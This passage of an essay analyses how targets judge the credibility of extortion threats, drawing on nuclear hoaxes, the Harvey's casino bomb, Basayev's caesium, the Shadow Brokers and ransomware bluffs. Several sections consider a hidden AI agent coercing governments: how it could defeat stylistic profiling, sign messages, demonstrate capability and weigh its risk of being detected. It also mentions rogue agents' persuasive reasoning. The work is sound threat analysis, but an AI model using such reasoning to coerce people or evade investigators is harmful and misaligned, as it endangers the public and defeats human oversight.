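The drawing was evidence that the sender knew something about nuclear weapons, but poor evidence that they had a bomb, since a 14-year-old without uranium could produce it.

In May 1974, a letter to the FBI demanded $200,000 and threatened to set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston. The threat turned out to be a hoax, but William Chambers, a physicist at Los Alamos, had to assemble a search team quickly. Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, two officials at the agency that runs the team's successor, call the result a debacle in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and nobody had brought the power drills needed to fit radiation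 detectors into the rented vans.

The letter's sender didn't get the $200,000, but that November the threat led the Atomic Energy Commission to make its Nevada office responsible for finding lost or stolen weapons and responding to nuclear bomb threats. The office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST, now the Nuclear Emergency Support Team), whose members mostly kept their ordinary jobs at the weapons laboratories.

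Searching is a slow way to find out whether a threat is real. In October 2001 the CIA told President Bush that a source had reported a stolen Soviet nuclear weapon, possibly on its way to New York. Tilden and Boyd report that the search lasted almost four years. The searchers' list of warehouses, storage units and other likely places grew to more than 900, and they started again when they finished it. They never got a worrying reading. But a hidden weapon is hard to detect, so each search that found nothing was only slight evidence that there was no bomb. Officials therefore had good reason to learn as much as they could from a message before sending anyone to search.

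### Three judgments about one message

In 1977 the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded a project to assess nuclear threats systematically. According to the background to a 1985 report on the work, reproduced by The Black Vault, the project brought together specialists from the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, the Syracuse Research Corporation and RAND. Reed dates the resulting programme to 1978 and credits it to Fred Jessen, a Livermore scientist who had earlier equipped a van to search for nuclear devices.

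The assessors judged each threat in three ways:

- **Technical feasibility:** whether the device or material could do what the sender claimed.
- **Operational practicality:** whether the sender could plausibly have obtained it and carried out the plan.
- **Behavioural resolve:** whether the writer seemed likely to go through with it.

Two teams always cross-checked each other's conclusions, and decision-makers then received advice on whether to deploy. Keeping the judgments separate matters because a threat can be credible on one but not on another. For example, a retired weapons designer could describe a bomb correctly in every detail but have no plutonium.

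To judge whether a threat was technically credible, Livermore kept a computer loaded with thousands of pages of public writing about nuclear weapons. Time reported that these included newspaper cuttings, scientific articles and passages from spy novels. Livermore used the computer to compare the threat with this material and see whether the writer understood the subject or had copied from a Tom Clancy book.

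A bluffer who knew some physics was much harder to deal with. In 1975 somebody demanded $30 million not to blow up New York City and enclosed a drawing. Tilden and Boyd quote a later description of it as "obviously made by someone who had more than a passing acquaintance with nuclear physics". The FBI left a dummy ransom at the drop site, but nobody collected it, and the sender never wrote again. Officials recorded the case as a hoax without ever finding out who had made the drawing.

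The operational judgment could draw on facts outside the letter, especially whether any nuclear material was missing. *The Non-State Adversary* points out that even if the United States could account for every gram of its own material, a sender might have obtained some abroad.

### What a writer's style gave away

The behavioural judgment relied partly on stylistic analysis, which Murray Miron, a psycholinguist at Syracuse University, had developed with the FBI. Miron and the agent John Douglas explained the method in an FBI law enforcement bulletin (1979). An operator typed the threat into a computer, which sorted its words into more than 350 categories and counted features such as punctuation, misspellings and sentence construction. The categories came from earlier threats, including hoaxes and threats that the senders had carried out. The computer also compared the message with summaries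 of 15 million words of ordinary English and flagged anything unusual. Words that a writer used much more than other people did could help identify that writer.

In one case, someone sent a message threatening a flight from New York to Geneva. Miron concluded that the writer was a man of at least 50, born in Germany, who had lived in the United States for at least 20 years. The message ended with a row of numbers, which Miron decoded as a greeting to the FBI and a set of initials. One of the passengers matched the profile and some of the initials, and had signed similar messages in 1969.

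In another case, a masked man said on television that he was a Los Angeles police officer and that the force had death squads. Miron's analysis of his speech narrowed the suspects from 7,000 officers to five. About two years later, an officer resigned and admitted that he was the masked man and had made the story up. Miron had helped identify the speaker, which is a different problem from judging whether he was telling the truth.

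It's hard to know how well the method worked overall, because Miron and Douglas were describing their own technique and chose successes without giving an error rate. They acknowledged that it was still developing and had limited uses. Courts disagreed about whether to admit it as evidence. In 1977 a federal judge in Colorado refused to let a jury hear Miron's evidence against a man accused of threatening more than 250 companies, in some cases with infected ticks. The judge thought the analysis could help an investigation but was uncomfortable with a conviction that rested on it alone. Another court admitted such evidence the following year, in a case where the prosecution also had a fingerprint.

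Chung and Pennebaker (2011) also argue in *Using Computerized Text Analysis to Assess Threatening Communications and Behavior* that an assessor has to consider the sender's actions and the recipient's circumstances as well as the words of the threat.

### The uranium at Wilmington

On Monday 29 January 1979, the manager of General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington found a letter and a sample of uranium dioxide powder at his office door. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979), the writer claimed to have taken two five-gallon containers of the powder from the plant, and gave their serial numbers and their combined weight of about 145 pounds. He demanded $100,000 by Thursday and threatened otherwise to send samples to newspaper editors, senators and anti-nuclear campaigners. He said he would then demand another $100,000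 not to scatter a container of the powder through a large city.

The manager checked the serial numbers, which were genuine, and found that the containers were missing. In *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident*, Hendry (1980), a General Electric employee, says that the company had already noticed and had started an internal investigation before the letter arrived.

The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *One Hour Technical and Operational Assessment* (1979) is an example of the new method. The assessors judged the threat real on both technical grounds, with moderate confidence, and operational grounds, with high confidence. The missing containers suggested that the writer had them or knew where they were, and the sample gave him some credibility. The assessors also noted that he was asking for little money, and thought he was probably an employee acting alone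 for financial gain.

The assessors were right not to rely on the powder alone, because a worker at a uranium plant might have scraped together a small sample without stealing two containers. An employee who had heard that the containers were missing might also have pretended to be the thief, if he could find out their serial numbers. It would have been much harder for a bluffer to supply both the powder and the right serial numbers while the containers were missing. The company could also check all three within hours, because the stolen property was its own.

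The writer sent a second vial to the managing editor of the local newspaper. In the note with it, he described the contents as uranium and as "death", and told the editor to call the plant manager for more information, so that his victim would authenticate the threat.

He had proved that he had the uranium, but not that it could do what he implied. A list of records released under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FOIA/PA-2008-0119* (2008) gives the enrichment as 2.6 per cent, suitable for reactor fuel but far too low for a bomb. Scattering it through a city would have caused alarm and an expensive clean-up, but far fewer deaths than a nuclear explosion.

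The proof also helped to catch him, because few people could have known the serial numbers or reached the containers. Miron and the NEST scientists inferred from the letter that the writer worked at the plant and had no technical training, and Tilden and Boyd say both inferences were correct. The FBI narrowed its list of suspects and, on the day of the deadline, arrested a temporary employee of a contractor. He led the authorities to the containers in a nearby field. He had taken them the previous Friday night, after getting through the gate with a Florida driving licence instead of a badge.

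A year later, another extortionist proved possession by delivering the weapon. In August 1980, men pretending to deliver a copying machine left a large metal box at Harvey's casino near Lake Tahoe. A note demanded $3 million and warned that nobody could disarm the bomb. Experts from the FBI, the military and NEST X-rayed it and studied it for more than 30 hours. They evacuated the area and tried to separate the detonators from nearly half a ton of dynamite, but the bomb exploded and wrecked much of the building, though nobody was hurt. Letting a target examine a weapon therefore doesn't always enable the target to disable it. The bomb wasn't nuclear, but NEST's leaders immediately wondered what they would do about an atomic bomb with similar defences.

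### How much the record can show

Labelling every nuclear threat a hoax without reading it would have been correct about 349 times in 350, so the record shows very little about how often the assessors would miss a real threat. They passed the one clear test in the public record, the Wilmington case.

The record is more useful for estimating false alarms. By Richelson's figures, the team deployed for about 12 per cent of the threats it evaluated, nearly all of them hoaxes. Even if it would have deployed for every real threat, a decision to deploy would be only about eight times as likely for a real threat as for a hoax. If 1 threat in 350 were real, that decision would raise the probability that a given threat was real to only about 2 per cent. Time's figure of 30 mobilisations would give about 1 per cent.

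A team like this should therefore expect to find nothing on nearly every trip. The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a nuclear crisis?* describes one such trip in about 1998, after NEST received a tip that a nuclear device was crossing South Dakota on a train. NEST's leaders judged the threat credible and a team rushed out with detectors in suitcases, but the threat was a hoax.

About 350 threats without a real bomb don't prove that the next one will be false. If 1 threat in 117 were real, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no real ones in 350. That calculation also assumes that future senders will resemble past ones.

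The government also keeps some of the most informative cases secret. The Week's *Stopping nuclear terror* reports that NEST responded to about 125 calls between 1975 and 2000, and judged all but 30 to be hoaxes or unsubstantiated. The agency said several of the 30 were blackmail attempts by people in the nuclear industry, but it would not give details. Those people may have had real access, as the Wilmington thief did, so the public record could understate how often an extortionist has real evidence. Even for Wilmington, the seven messages and letters in the 2008 release are all redacted.

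It is also unclear whether easier access to weapons would turn more hoaxers into attackers. *The Non-State Adversary* notes that people kept making hoax bomb threats even though dynamite was easy to get. But it also suggests that some nuclear hoaxers would have carried out a real threat if they had been able to.

### Code words and identifying numbers

An anonymous sender can build a reputation if the target can tell that several messages come from the same source. In June 1993, Theodore Kaczynski, the American mail bomber known as the Unabomber, wrote to the *New York Times* in the name of a group called FC. He pointed out that the letter's postmark came before a newsworthy event that was about to happen, and two of his bombs went off that week. He also included a nine-digit number, in the format of a US Social Security number, that would identify future messages from FC.

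The postmark linked the first letter to the bombs, and the number linked later letters to the first. By 1995 nobody doubted that FC could kill people. Kaczynski offered to stop if a major newspaper published his 35,000-word manifesto. The FBI and the Attorney General recommended publication, and the *Washington Post* printed it, sharing the cost with the *New York Times*. He is a rare example of an anonymous sender who got what he demanded, but publication led to his capture. His brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, and FBI agents arrested Kaczynski the following April.

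The Irish Republican Army used code words for a similar purpose. Its callers gave a word that the police or a newsroom already knew, so the authorities could tell an IRA warning from a prank. In June 1996 a coded warning gave police in Manchester time to clear tens of thousands of people from the city centre before a huge lorry bomb exploded. The blast injured more than 200 people but killed nobody. In April 1997 coded warnings emptied Aintree racecourse just before the Grand National. No bomb exploded, but the organisers postponed the race for two days.

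The code identified the caller on both occasions, but it couldn't show whether there was a bomb. After Manchester, the IRA could empty a racecourse with a phone call because the police knew that bombs had followed other coded warnings. A hidden agent making its first threat would have no such record. It could link its later messages with digital signatures, which are more secure than the number Kaczynski used because anyone who saw his number could copy it, while a signature can't be copied onto a new message. But a signature shows only that the sender holds the same secret key as before, and an agent could pass its key to a successor that had different plans or had lost the weapon.

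### When an AI writes the letter

*The Non-State Adversary* warned in 1977 that a hoax by someone very knowledgeable about nuclear matters would be difficult to dismiss on technical and behavioural assessment alone. Few hoaxers then had that knowledge, but an AI model can now supply much of it. Mistakes still help the target judge a threat, and garbled physics like that in the first Orlando note would count heavily against a sender who claimed to be a superhuman AI. Livermore's comparison with published texts would still catch a sender who copied from a novel, but a model can write new sentences, so the lack of a match would be very weak evidence that the threat was real.

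An AI author would weaken stylistic analysis more. Miron assumed that people's word choices and mistakes reflect their birthplace, age and education. The style of an AI-written message depends on the model's training and instructions, so an analyst might profile a character that the model was playing. Even if the analyst could identify the model, any of its users might have sent the message. Comparing the text with a suspect's letters would also fail if the suspect had written none of it. The target would have particular trouble telling an autonomous agent from a person using a model to impersonate one, and for now the impersonator seems much more likely.

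Judging resolve from a message is even harder. Miron's categories came partly from threats whose outcomes investigators knew. There is no comparable collection of threats from autonomous AI agents, so an assessor cannot know which features of such a message tend to precede an attack.

Operational checks are the most reliable because they depend on facts outside the message. The serial numbers at Wilmington would have been just as convincing in a letter written by a machine. But the company could check them because it had a list of its containers and could see that two were gone. If an agent claimed to have made a weapon from scratch, the target would have no such list. The target could still ask who supplied the materials, where the work was done and whether any person helped.

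Several of the methods used to catch past senders depended on the sender having a body and a place to live. The Orlando boy mowed a lawn, and the Wilmington thief had a job and a car. A person hiding behind an AI persona can still be caught in these ways, so ordinary detective work remains useful against the most likely kind of sender. It would be less useful against an agent with no human partners, although the agent would still need computers, and somebody would own them or pay for their electricity.

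Using two teams is still sound, as long as they don't both rely on the same AI model. If they did, a passage as persuasive as the rogue agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case could mislead both teams at once.

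## Demonstrations and what they cost the threatener

Most of the senders American officials assessed had offered only a letter. Someone who has a weapon can also use it once on a limited scale, or leave it where the target can examine it. Either is much better evidence of the weapon's existence than a letter. But a demonstration may use up the weapon, and it gives investigators material to analyze.

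### The demonstration that nobody held

In June 1945 the United States was weeks away from testing an atomic bomb and had to decide how the world should learn about it. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, opposed dropping it on Japan without warning. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they proposed exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations, then the name of the alliance against the Axis powers. They wanted a postwar agreement to ban nuclear weapons, and doubted that other countries would trust the United States after it had built such a weapon in secret and suddenly used it.

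They also expected a demonstration to start an arms race in earnest by the next morning, and thought other countries would need eight to ten years to draw level. If an international agreement was hopeless, they preferred to show nothing for as long as possible, so that rivals would have to work without knowing for certain that the bomb could be built. A foreign physicist who watched the explosion would learn that a working design existed, though nothing about the design itself.

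Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked four leading physicists on the project for their view. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied on 16 June that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the panel had a different audience in mind from Franck's committee, which wanted to reassure allies. The panel was asking whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. That was much harder than reassuring allies, because Japan's leaders would have to believe in the bomb and also conclude that fighting on was pointless.

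The panel gave almost no reasons, but Stimson later supplied some in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947). The New Mexico test could not prove that any particular bomb would explode when dropped from an aircraft, and he thought nothing would damage the effort to obtain a surrender more than a demonstration followed by a dud. The United States also had "no bombs to waste", and he believed that Japan's leaders needed a tremendous shock. Stimson was defending his own decision, and on 1 June, before Franck's group had finished its report, the committee he chaired had recommended using the bomb without warning. Still, the worry about a dud seems reasonable. A failed demonstration would have been worse than none because it would have given Japan a good reason to disbelieve the next threat.

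Von Hippel and Yoshida consider two possible harmless displays of the atomic bomb. A night-time explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to about a tenth of its peak brightness within eight seconds. Few officials would have seen it, it might have blinded some of those who did, and it would have left no lasting evidence of destruction. An explosion over a mountain forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have been visible from the city and would have flattened and burned trees across an area 3 kilometres wide, which anyone could have inspected afterwards. They think the forest explosion might possibly have had as much effect on ending the war as bombing two distant cities.

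### What Japan still doubted after Hiroshima

Even after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Japan took two days to confirm that the bomb was atomic. At a cabinet meeting the day after the bombing, the army would not accept that it was and wanted to wait for a report from its own investigators, according to *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007).

Others accepted that the bomb was atomic but doubted that there were many more. Kawabe Torashiro, the army's deputy chief of staff, said after the war that because he knew a considerable amount about atomic bombs, he had thought that even the Americans could not produce so many of them. He was right about the stock. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* reported Stimson's 1947 disclosure that the two bombs dropped on Japan were the only ones the United States had ready. But the factories were producing more as fast as they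 could, and National Geographic (2020) notes that a third bomb was only days away. Kawabe needed to know the rate of production, and a single explosion was poor evidence of that.

The Nagasaki bomb, on 9 August, proved that the United States had built more than one. The army minister, Anami Korechika, then said that the United States might have more than 100 bombs and that Tokyo might be next. Hasegawa finds that neither the bomb nor Anami's claim changed either side's position in the argument over surrender.

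Historians disagree about what made Japan surrender. Hasegawa thinks that the Soviet Union's entry into the war mattered more than the bombs, because Japan had been hoping that Moscow would mediate. Asada Sadao and Richard Frank give more weight to Hiroshima. They rely partly on a conversation on 8 August in which the emperor told his foreign minister that the war must end. Chijiwa, in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States*, puts that conversation at 4:40 in the afternoon. A telegram had arrived at noon from Japan's ambassador in Moscow, who had finally secured a meeting with the Soviet foreign minister for that night. The emperor may therefore have been urging a deal through Moscow instead of surrender on American terms. This weakens Asada's reading but doesn't settle the dispute, because the emperor and his minister also had Hiroshima on their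 minds.

Frank argues that if Japan's military could dismiss the American stockpile after losing two cities, a harmless explosion would have achieved nothing. This argument is strong, but Kawabe's account may weaken it. He also said that the shock was weaker because Tokyo had not been hit, and setting fire to a forest within sight of the capital would have avoided that problem. Chijiwa thinks that a warning or demonstration would at least have strengthened the Potsdam Declaration, the Allied ultimatum of late July, which did not mention the bomb and set no deadline.

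### Why one use says little about the next

A target that has seen one explosion may learn a little about whether the sender had more weapons from the sender's decision to use one. The explosion itself doesn't help, because a sender with a single weapon could also have caused it. But that sender would have nothing left to threaten with afterwards, so it should usually prefer to save the weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 in 5 senders with many weapons would demonstrate one, but only 1 in 5 senders with a single weapon would. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and a target that started at even odds should put the probability of more weapons at 80 per cent.

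But a sender with only one weapon can also work out that the target will take a demonstration as a sign of more weapons. It then has a reason to use its only weapon and bluff about having others. The more senders there are like this, the closer the likelihood ratio falls to 1.

A demonstration also may not prove that the threatener can act at scale. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when the United States should reveal secret weapons, notes that a state can demonstrate a technology before it has anything it could deploy. It can even demonstrate one it never intends to deploy, to make a rival waste money on countermeasures. Mahnken recommends this tactic to the Pentagon as an option, along with scepticism towards Chinese and Russian displays that look too good to be true. A target of extortion should be at least as sceptical, because a successful test shows only that something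 worked once, under conditions the sender chose.

### The caesium in Izmailovsky Park

In June 1995 Shamil Basayev, a Chechen separatist commander, seized more than 1,000 hostages in the Russian town of Budennovsk and escaped. Officials therefore had good reason to take him seriously that autumn, when he repeatedly threatened Russia with radioactive material. In October he displayed a container in the Chechen town of Shali and said that four more were already hidden in Russia. Russian security officials tended to doubt him but said they had to stay on guard, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Budennovsk Terrorist Renews Nuclear Threats*.

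According to Kolesnikova's *Case study*, on 21 November Basayev showed Elena Masyuk, a reporter for the Russian television channel NTV, a spot on a map of Izmailovsky Park in Moscow. Two days later she went there with a radiation meter and recovered a yellow package from a snowdrift. It held caesium-137, a radioactive isotope used in medicine and industry.

The Russian government now knew that Basayev had at least one radioactive source and that somebody working for him could get it into the capital. The second fact was probably more useful, because a spokesman for the atomic energy ministry had already said in October that Basayev probably had some low-grade material. Such material wasn't hard to find in Chechnya. Kolesnikova counts a radioactive waste site near Grozny and more than 20 other places there, including hospitals and laboratories, that the federal authorities had failed to control.

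Basayev also told NTV that his followers had packed two similar parcels with explosives and hidden them in Moscow, where they could create "mini-Chernobyls". The package in the park was no evidence that these existed, because a bluffer with one stolen source could have left it there and invented the others.

Basayev's use of a real sample also let the government measure it. The security service had the container in a laboratory by eleven that night. Frontline's *Izmailovsky Park* reports that the CIA thought it probably held only a small quantity of caesium. Russian officials described it as harmless to people walking past, and the interior minister said it was "not dangerous in any way", according to the Associated Press' *No More 'Hot Spots' Found In Moscow*. The officials had an obvious interest in calming the public, but the measurements seem to have supported them. A sender who shows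 a weak sample may leave the target less worried than when it had to imagine the contents.

Reeves reports in *Nuclear stunt strikes fear in heart of Russia* that the authorities searched the city with 46 mobile sensors and found nothing unusual. They also tightened security on the roads and at stations and airports, but denied any connection to Basayev. Many Muscovites were frightened. Basayev displayed another container in December, but neither of the supposed bombs went off.

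Bale, a researcher on weapons proliferation, finds that Basayev's radiological and nuclear threats had no tangible effect on Russian behaviour, except perhaps to harden it. Basayev stopped making them after a ceasefire in 1996. Russia did, however, give him safe passage from Budennovsk in exchange for the hostages, and it withdrew from Chechnya after his side recaptured Grozny. Bale suggests that the threats were mostly psychological warfare, since Basayev repeatedly failed to carry them out. Another possible reason they failed is that a concession over the caesium would have left Basayev with whatever else he had, whereas freeing the hostages removed the danger to them.

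### The bomb at Harvey's casino

In August 1980, the extortionist at Harvey's casino displayed the whole weapon instead of a sample. Local investigators were used to extortion attempts against casinos, which almost always involved a fake device or no bomb at all, according to Counter-IED Report's *Blast from the past*. The authorities would probably have doubted a letter alone, but the box beside the letter convinced them almost at once.

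The scale wasn't in doubt either, because the box was already in the building. But the target couldn't know whether paying would make anyone safer. The extortionist might have taken the money and left the bomb to explode, or might not have known how to disarm it.

The FBI persuaded the casino's owner, Harvey Gross, to take part in a fake payoff meant to delay the explosion and catch the extortionist. Tahoe Quarterly's *The Man Behind the Bomb* reports that the exchange failed, probably because the extortionist bungled it. Banning writes that the extortionist had planned a second attempt, but the bomb went off first. He received no money, even though he had proved his capability about as well as anyone could.

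After the explosion, he had nothing left to offer in exchange for the ransom. Gross spent $18 million on repairs and better security, six times the ransom, so paying might have been cheaper if it had worked. But the FBI now had a crime scene, and the reward for information rose to $500,000. Investigators took about a year to identify János Birges, a retired businessman who had gambled away his savings, partly at Harvey's, and had made his two teenage sons help him. *How to Catch a Criminal* attributes the breakthrough to a tipster's call. The sons cooperated and received suspended sentences, and Birges died in jail in 1996.

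The government also learned from the weapon. According to an account of the case reposted by Visual Guidance Ltd (2009), the FBI trained its staff on a replica built for the trial. Anyone who reused the design would have faced people who had practised on it. Reed writes that NEST's mission also grew to include sophisticated conventional bombs.

Birges's accomplices lived in his house, a weakness that software doesn't share. But a hidden agent that wanted to display a physical weapon would need someone to carry it, and that person could inform on the agent for a reward.

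### Attacks with no claimant, or the wrong one

Basayev could direct a reporter to his package, and the letter at Harvey's lay beside the bomb. Many attacks have no such link to the sender. In *Lying About Terrorism* (2014), Erin Kearns, Brendan Conlon and Joseph Young note that more than half of terrorist attacks have no credible claim of responsibility. Some groups stay silent about their attacks, some claim other people's, and some attack in a way that will make a rival look guilty. All three can be rational, because a claim brings attention and a reputation for power, but it also lets the victim know whom to punish.

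Groups sometimes claim attacks that never happened. When a blackout hit much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario in August 2003, a group calling itself the Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigades claimed responsibility. The joint American and Canadian investigation found no evidence of a malicious act. Power lines had touched overgrown trees, and a software fault had kept the operators from noticing.

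A deadly attack can be just as hard to attribute. In September 1999, bombs destroyed apartment buildings in Moscow and other Russian cities, killing more than 300 people. The official account blamed Chechen fighters under Basayev and his deputy, but Bale mentions circumstantial evidence that the Russian security service was responsible, and describes the case as still murky after several years of investigation. A government that received a demand the next day would have known that someone had explosives and was willing to use them, but it would still have needed to determine whether the person making the demand had planted the bombs.

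A prediction is much better evidence than a claim made afterwards. Kaczynski's letter was so effective because it was postmarked before his bombs exploded, although somebody who had overheard the plan could have posted the same letter. An advance warning also gives the target a chance to prevent the event, and a vague one can fit whatever happens next. If a sender warns of "serious disruption" within a month, some computer system will probably fail in that time without the sender's involvement. The target should therefore ask how many events would have counted as a success, and how often they happen anyway.

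Investigators can also withhold some details of an attack from the news and check whether a claimant knows them. This works well against someone who learned of the attack from television, but less well against an agent that has been reading the investigators' email, because the agent could then describe the withheld details of an attack it had no part in.

### How a target may respond to being convinced

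A demonstration that convinces the target may still fail to get the sender what it wants. A target that doubts the sender's capability has a reason to wait. Once that doubt is gone, complying looks more attractive, but so does an all-out effort to destroy the sender. A government that had treated an anonymous letter as a police matter might shut down data centres after an attack that killed people, and it would have much more public support for doing so.

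It's hard to say how often coercion hardens a target, because historians mostly have to work from a few disputed cases. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) instead used experiments, asking British members of parliament and samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to take certain kinds of military action. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. Some evidence, not consistent across the studies, suggested that a threat worked better still if an automated system would carry it out. But among the public, automated threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, compared with vague threats. A threat may therefore win the immediate dispute but leave the sender facing a better-armed opponent.

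These respondents already knew that Russia had nuclear weapons, so the experiments mainly concern resolve. They also involved no deaths. People who have just watched an attack on their own country may react quite differently from people reading about Estonia, and probably with more anger.

Schwartz and Horowitz also explain why it is generally harder to make a target do something than to deter it from acting. A deterred government can say it never meant to act, but one that meets a demand has visibly given in, which most leaders would hate. A public demonstration makes this worse because everyone knows what the government is giving in to. A hidden agent might therefore prefer to demonstrate privately, but it would then depend on the target to keep the secret.

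### When a demonstration works

Demonstrations are most convincing when the target can see for itself that the sender could repeat them. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in three days, which suggested that it might not need to invade. Japan's leaders were slow to see this, but some did. On 13 August the prime minister, Suzuki Kantaro, told the cabinet that atomic bombs had nullified the traditional form of homeland defence. Asada takes this as a sign that Suzuki now feared the United States would keep dropping atomic bombs instead of invading, in which case the army's plan to bleed an invading force would be useless.

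Everybody also knew that the United States had dropped the bombs and had the industry to make them. Japanese officials could misjudge whether the next bomb would take a week or a year, but they could hardly doubt that the United States was able to build one. The IRA had no such industry, but its earlier bombings made its coded warnings credible.

Whether a demonstration can be repeated also depends on whether revealing the capability lets the target defend against it. If the attack relied on a mistake that the target can fix within days, the target has much less to fear from a second attempt.

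A hidden sender that repeated a demonstration to prove it could do so would increase its cumulative risk of being found. If each demonstration independently had a 20 per cent chance of leading investigators to the sender, the probability that they had found it after three would be 1 minus 0.8 cubed, or about 49 per cent. Later demonstrations would probably be riskier, since investigators could compare them with earlier ones and would be expecting another. The United States did not face this risk when it bombed Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima, because its location was already known.

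Some threats can't be demonstrated on a small scale. A pathogen that spreads between people wouldn't stay within a test area, so releasing it as a warning could amount to carrying out the threat. By contrast, an agent with a foothold in several systems might briefly switch off only one.

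## Evidence of access to computer systems and stolen data

A thief who has copied a company's customer records can prove it by sending the company ten of them. The company checks that they match and knows that the thief can still publish the rest. The thief loses almost nothing by revealing this sample, whereas Birges had nothing left to threaten with once his bomb had exploded.

Possession of stolen information is the easiest capability to prove because it removes most of the usual gaps between the five claims. An agent that knows a secret already has it, whereas an agent that knows how to obtain a pathogen may not have one. Releasing the secret takes only a website or an email, so there is little doubt that the threat would work. The target can change its passwords and remove the intruder, but it can't take back information that has already been copied.

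Most stolen data couldn't cause a catastrophe, though. Publishing a hospital's records could ruin lives but wouldn't destroy a city. The worst cases involve information that is itself dangerous, such as the names of spies or a state's hacking tools.

### How much a sample proves

The target learns much more about the size of a theft if it chooses which records the sender must produce. A sample chosen by the sender shows little, because somebody with only ten records can send all ten and claim to have ten million more. Suppose a company has a million customers and asks for the records of 20 chosen at random. A thief with half the file would have about one chance in a million of holding all 20 (0.5 to the 20th power). A thief with nine-tenths of the file would have about a 12 per cent chance. Producing all 20 records therefore rules out a small theft, but doesn't show that the thief has the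 whole file.

A refusal to answer should also count more heavily against a claim of data theft than against a claim to have a pathogen, because a real data thief nearly always has evidence that is safe to show, while someone with a real pathogen may not. If a company asks for particular records and gets only more threats, it has good reason to suspect a bluff.

If the newest record is two years old, the sender may have bought a file from an old theft and have no access to the company's systems now.

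### The Shadow Brokers

On 15 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of what it said were "cyber weapons" made by the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency. The group released some of the files for free to prove that the others were authentic, and kept those encrypted for the winning bidder. Biddle (2016), in *The NSA Leak Is Real, Snowden Documents Confirm*, describes a week of heated debate among security experts about where the code came from.

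Outsiders could check whether the sample worked. It contained code for breaking into firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a company's network. Fortune (2016) reported that companies were rushing to respond. Cisco, one of the manufacturers, confirmed that some of the code exploited a flaw it had not known about. A hoaxer would have found such code very hard to fake, but Cisco's confirmation didn't show who had written it.

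Another leak linked the sample to the NSA. The Intercept, a news site, had unpublished documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. One, a training document, mentioned a 16-character tracking code, "ace02468bdf13579", used in certain hacking operations. The Hill's *New Snowden docs vouch for NSA leak's authenticity* reports that the same code appeared in the sample, in a section labelled SECONDDATE, which was also the programme's name in the secret documents. The security researcher Matt Suiche told The Intercept (2016) that there was "no way" this was a coincidence.

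Two programmers might conceivably type the same string independently, because it follows a pattern. It lists the even digits of the hexadecimal system that programmers use, with the letters first, and then the odd digits in the same way. The Hill explains that two random strings of that length are very unlikely to match, with a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10²⁴ if each character could be any lowercase letter or digit, but those odds don't apply to a patterned string. Coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for the string appearing under the same secret programme name in both places. A bluffer would have needed to see the NSA's documents before writing the code.

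The public could check the sample because a news outlet happened to hold a matching document, whereas the NSA could compare it with its own files. A target can often judge a threat much better than outside observers can, which helps a sender who wants to convince only the target.

The sample convinced people, but the auction raised almost nothing. Its rules let the group keep the losing bids, and a buyer could not know whether the group would hand over the files or sell them again. At Halloween the group released what it said were the network addresses of servers that the NSA-linked hackers had compromised. According to Fortune, the list allegedly covered hundreds of targets from the 2000s.

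In April 2017 the group gave away a set of tools for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had released a fix for the most serious flaw they exploited a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry worm used one of the tools to spread to more than 300,000 computers, encrypting their files and demanding $300 to $600 from each victim. Estimates of the damage run as high as $4 billion.

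Anyone who had accepted the first sample as genuine but dismissed the rest as a bluff would therefore have made a serious mistake. The sample was good evidence that the group had more NSA material but poor evidence of what that material could do, since code for attacking firewalls gave outsiders little reason to expect a global epidemic on Windows computers. It also didn't show how the group had obtained the files or whether it still had access to the NSA's systems. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* lists a press report from that September about investigators examining an operative's "mistake".

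### Extortion groups that exaggerate

Criminal gangs that steal data often list their victims on a website, with a few sample files and a deadline, but these claims are not always true. In June 2024 the ransomware gang LockBit falsely claimed to have 33 terabytes of data from the US Federal Reserve. The files it published were real but came from Evolve Bank & Trust, a far less important institution.

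Another group, Mogilevich, claimed in February 2024 to have stolen 189 gigabytes of data from Epic Games. It gave no public proof, and Epic found no evidence of a theft. Within days, the group admitted that it had invented its victims to swindle other criminals.

Old data can also make a new lie more convincing. Since 2018, scammers have sent huge numbers of emails in which they claim to have filmed the recipient through a webcam and quote one of the recipient's real passwords. The password usually comes from a breach at an unrelated company years before. It frightens people because it looks like something only a hacker would know. But a bluffer can get the password almost as easily as a real intruder can, so quoting it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

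In March 2025 the FBI warned about letters mailed to executives in the name of BianLian, a real extortion gang. The letters claimed that the gang had stolen company files, and they demanded between $250,000 and $500,000. Investigators found no sign of any intrusion, and the gang's name was weak evidence of one because anyone could use it.

It's hard to say what share of data-theft claims are false. Victims have reasons to deny real thefts, and gangs have reasons to claim fake ones, so counting the names on gangs' websites won't give a reliable figure.

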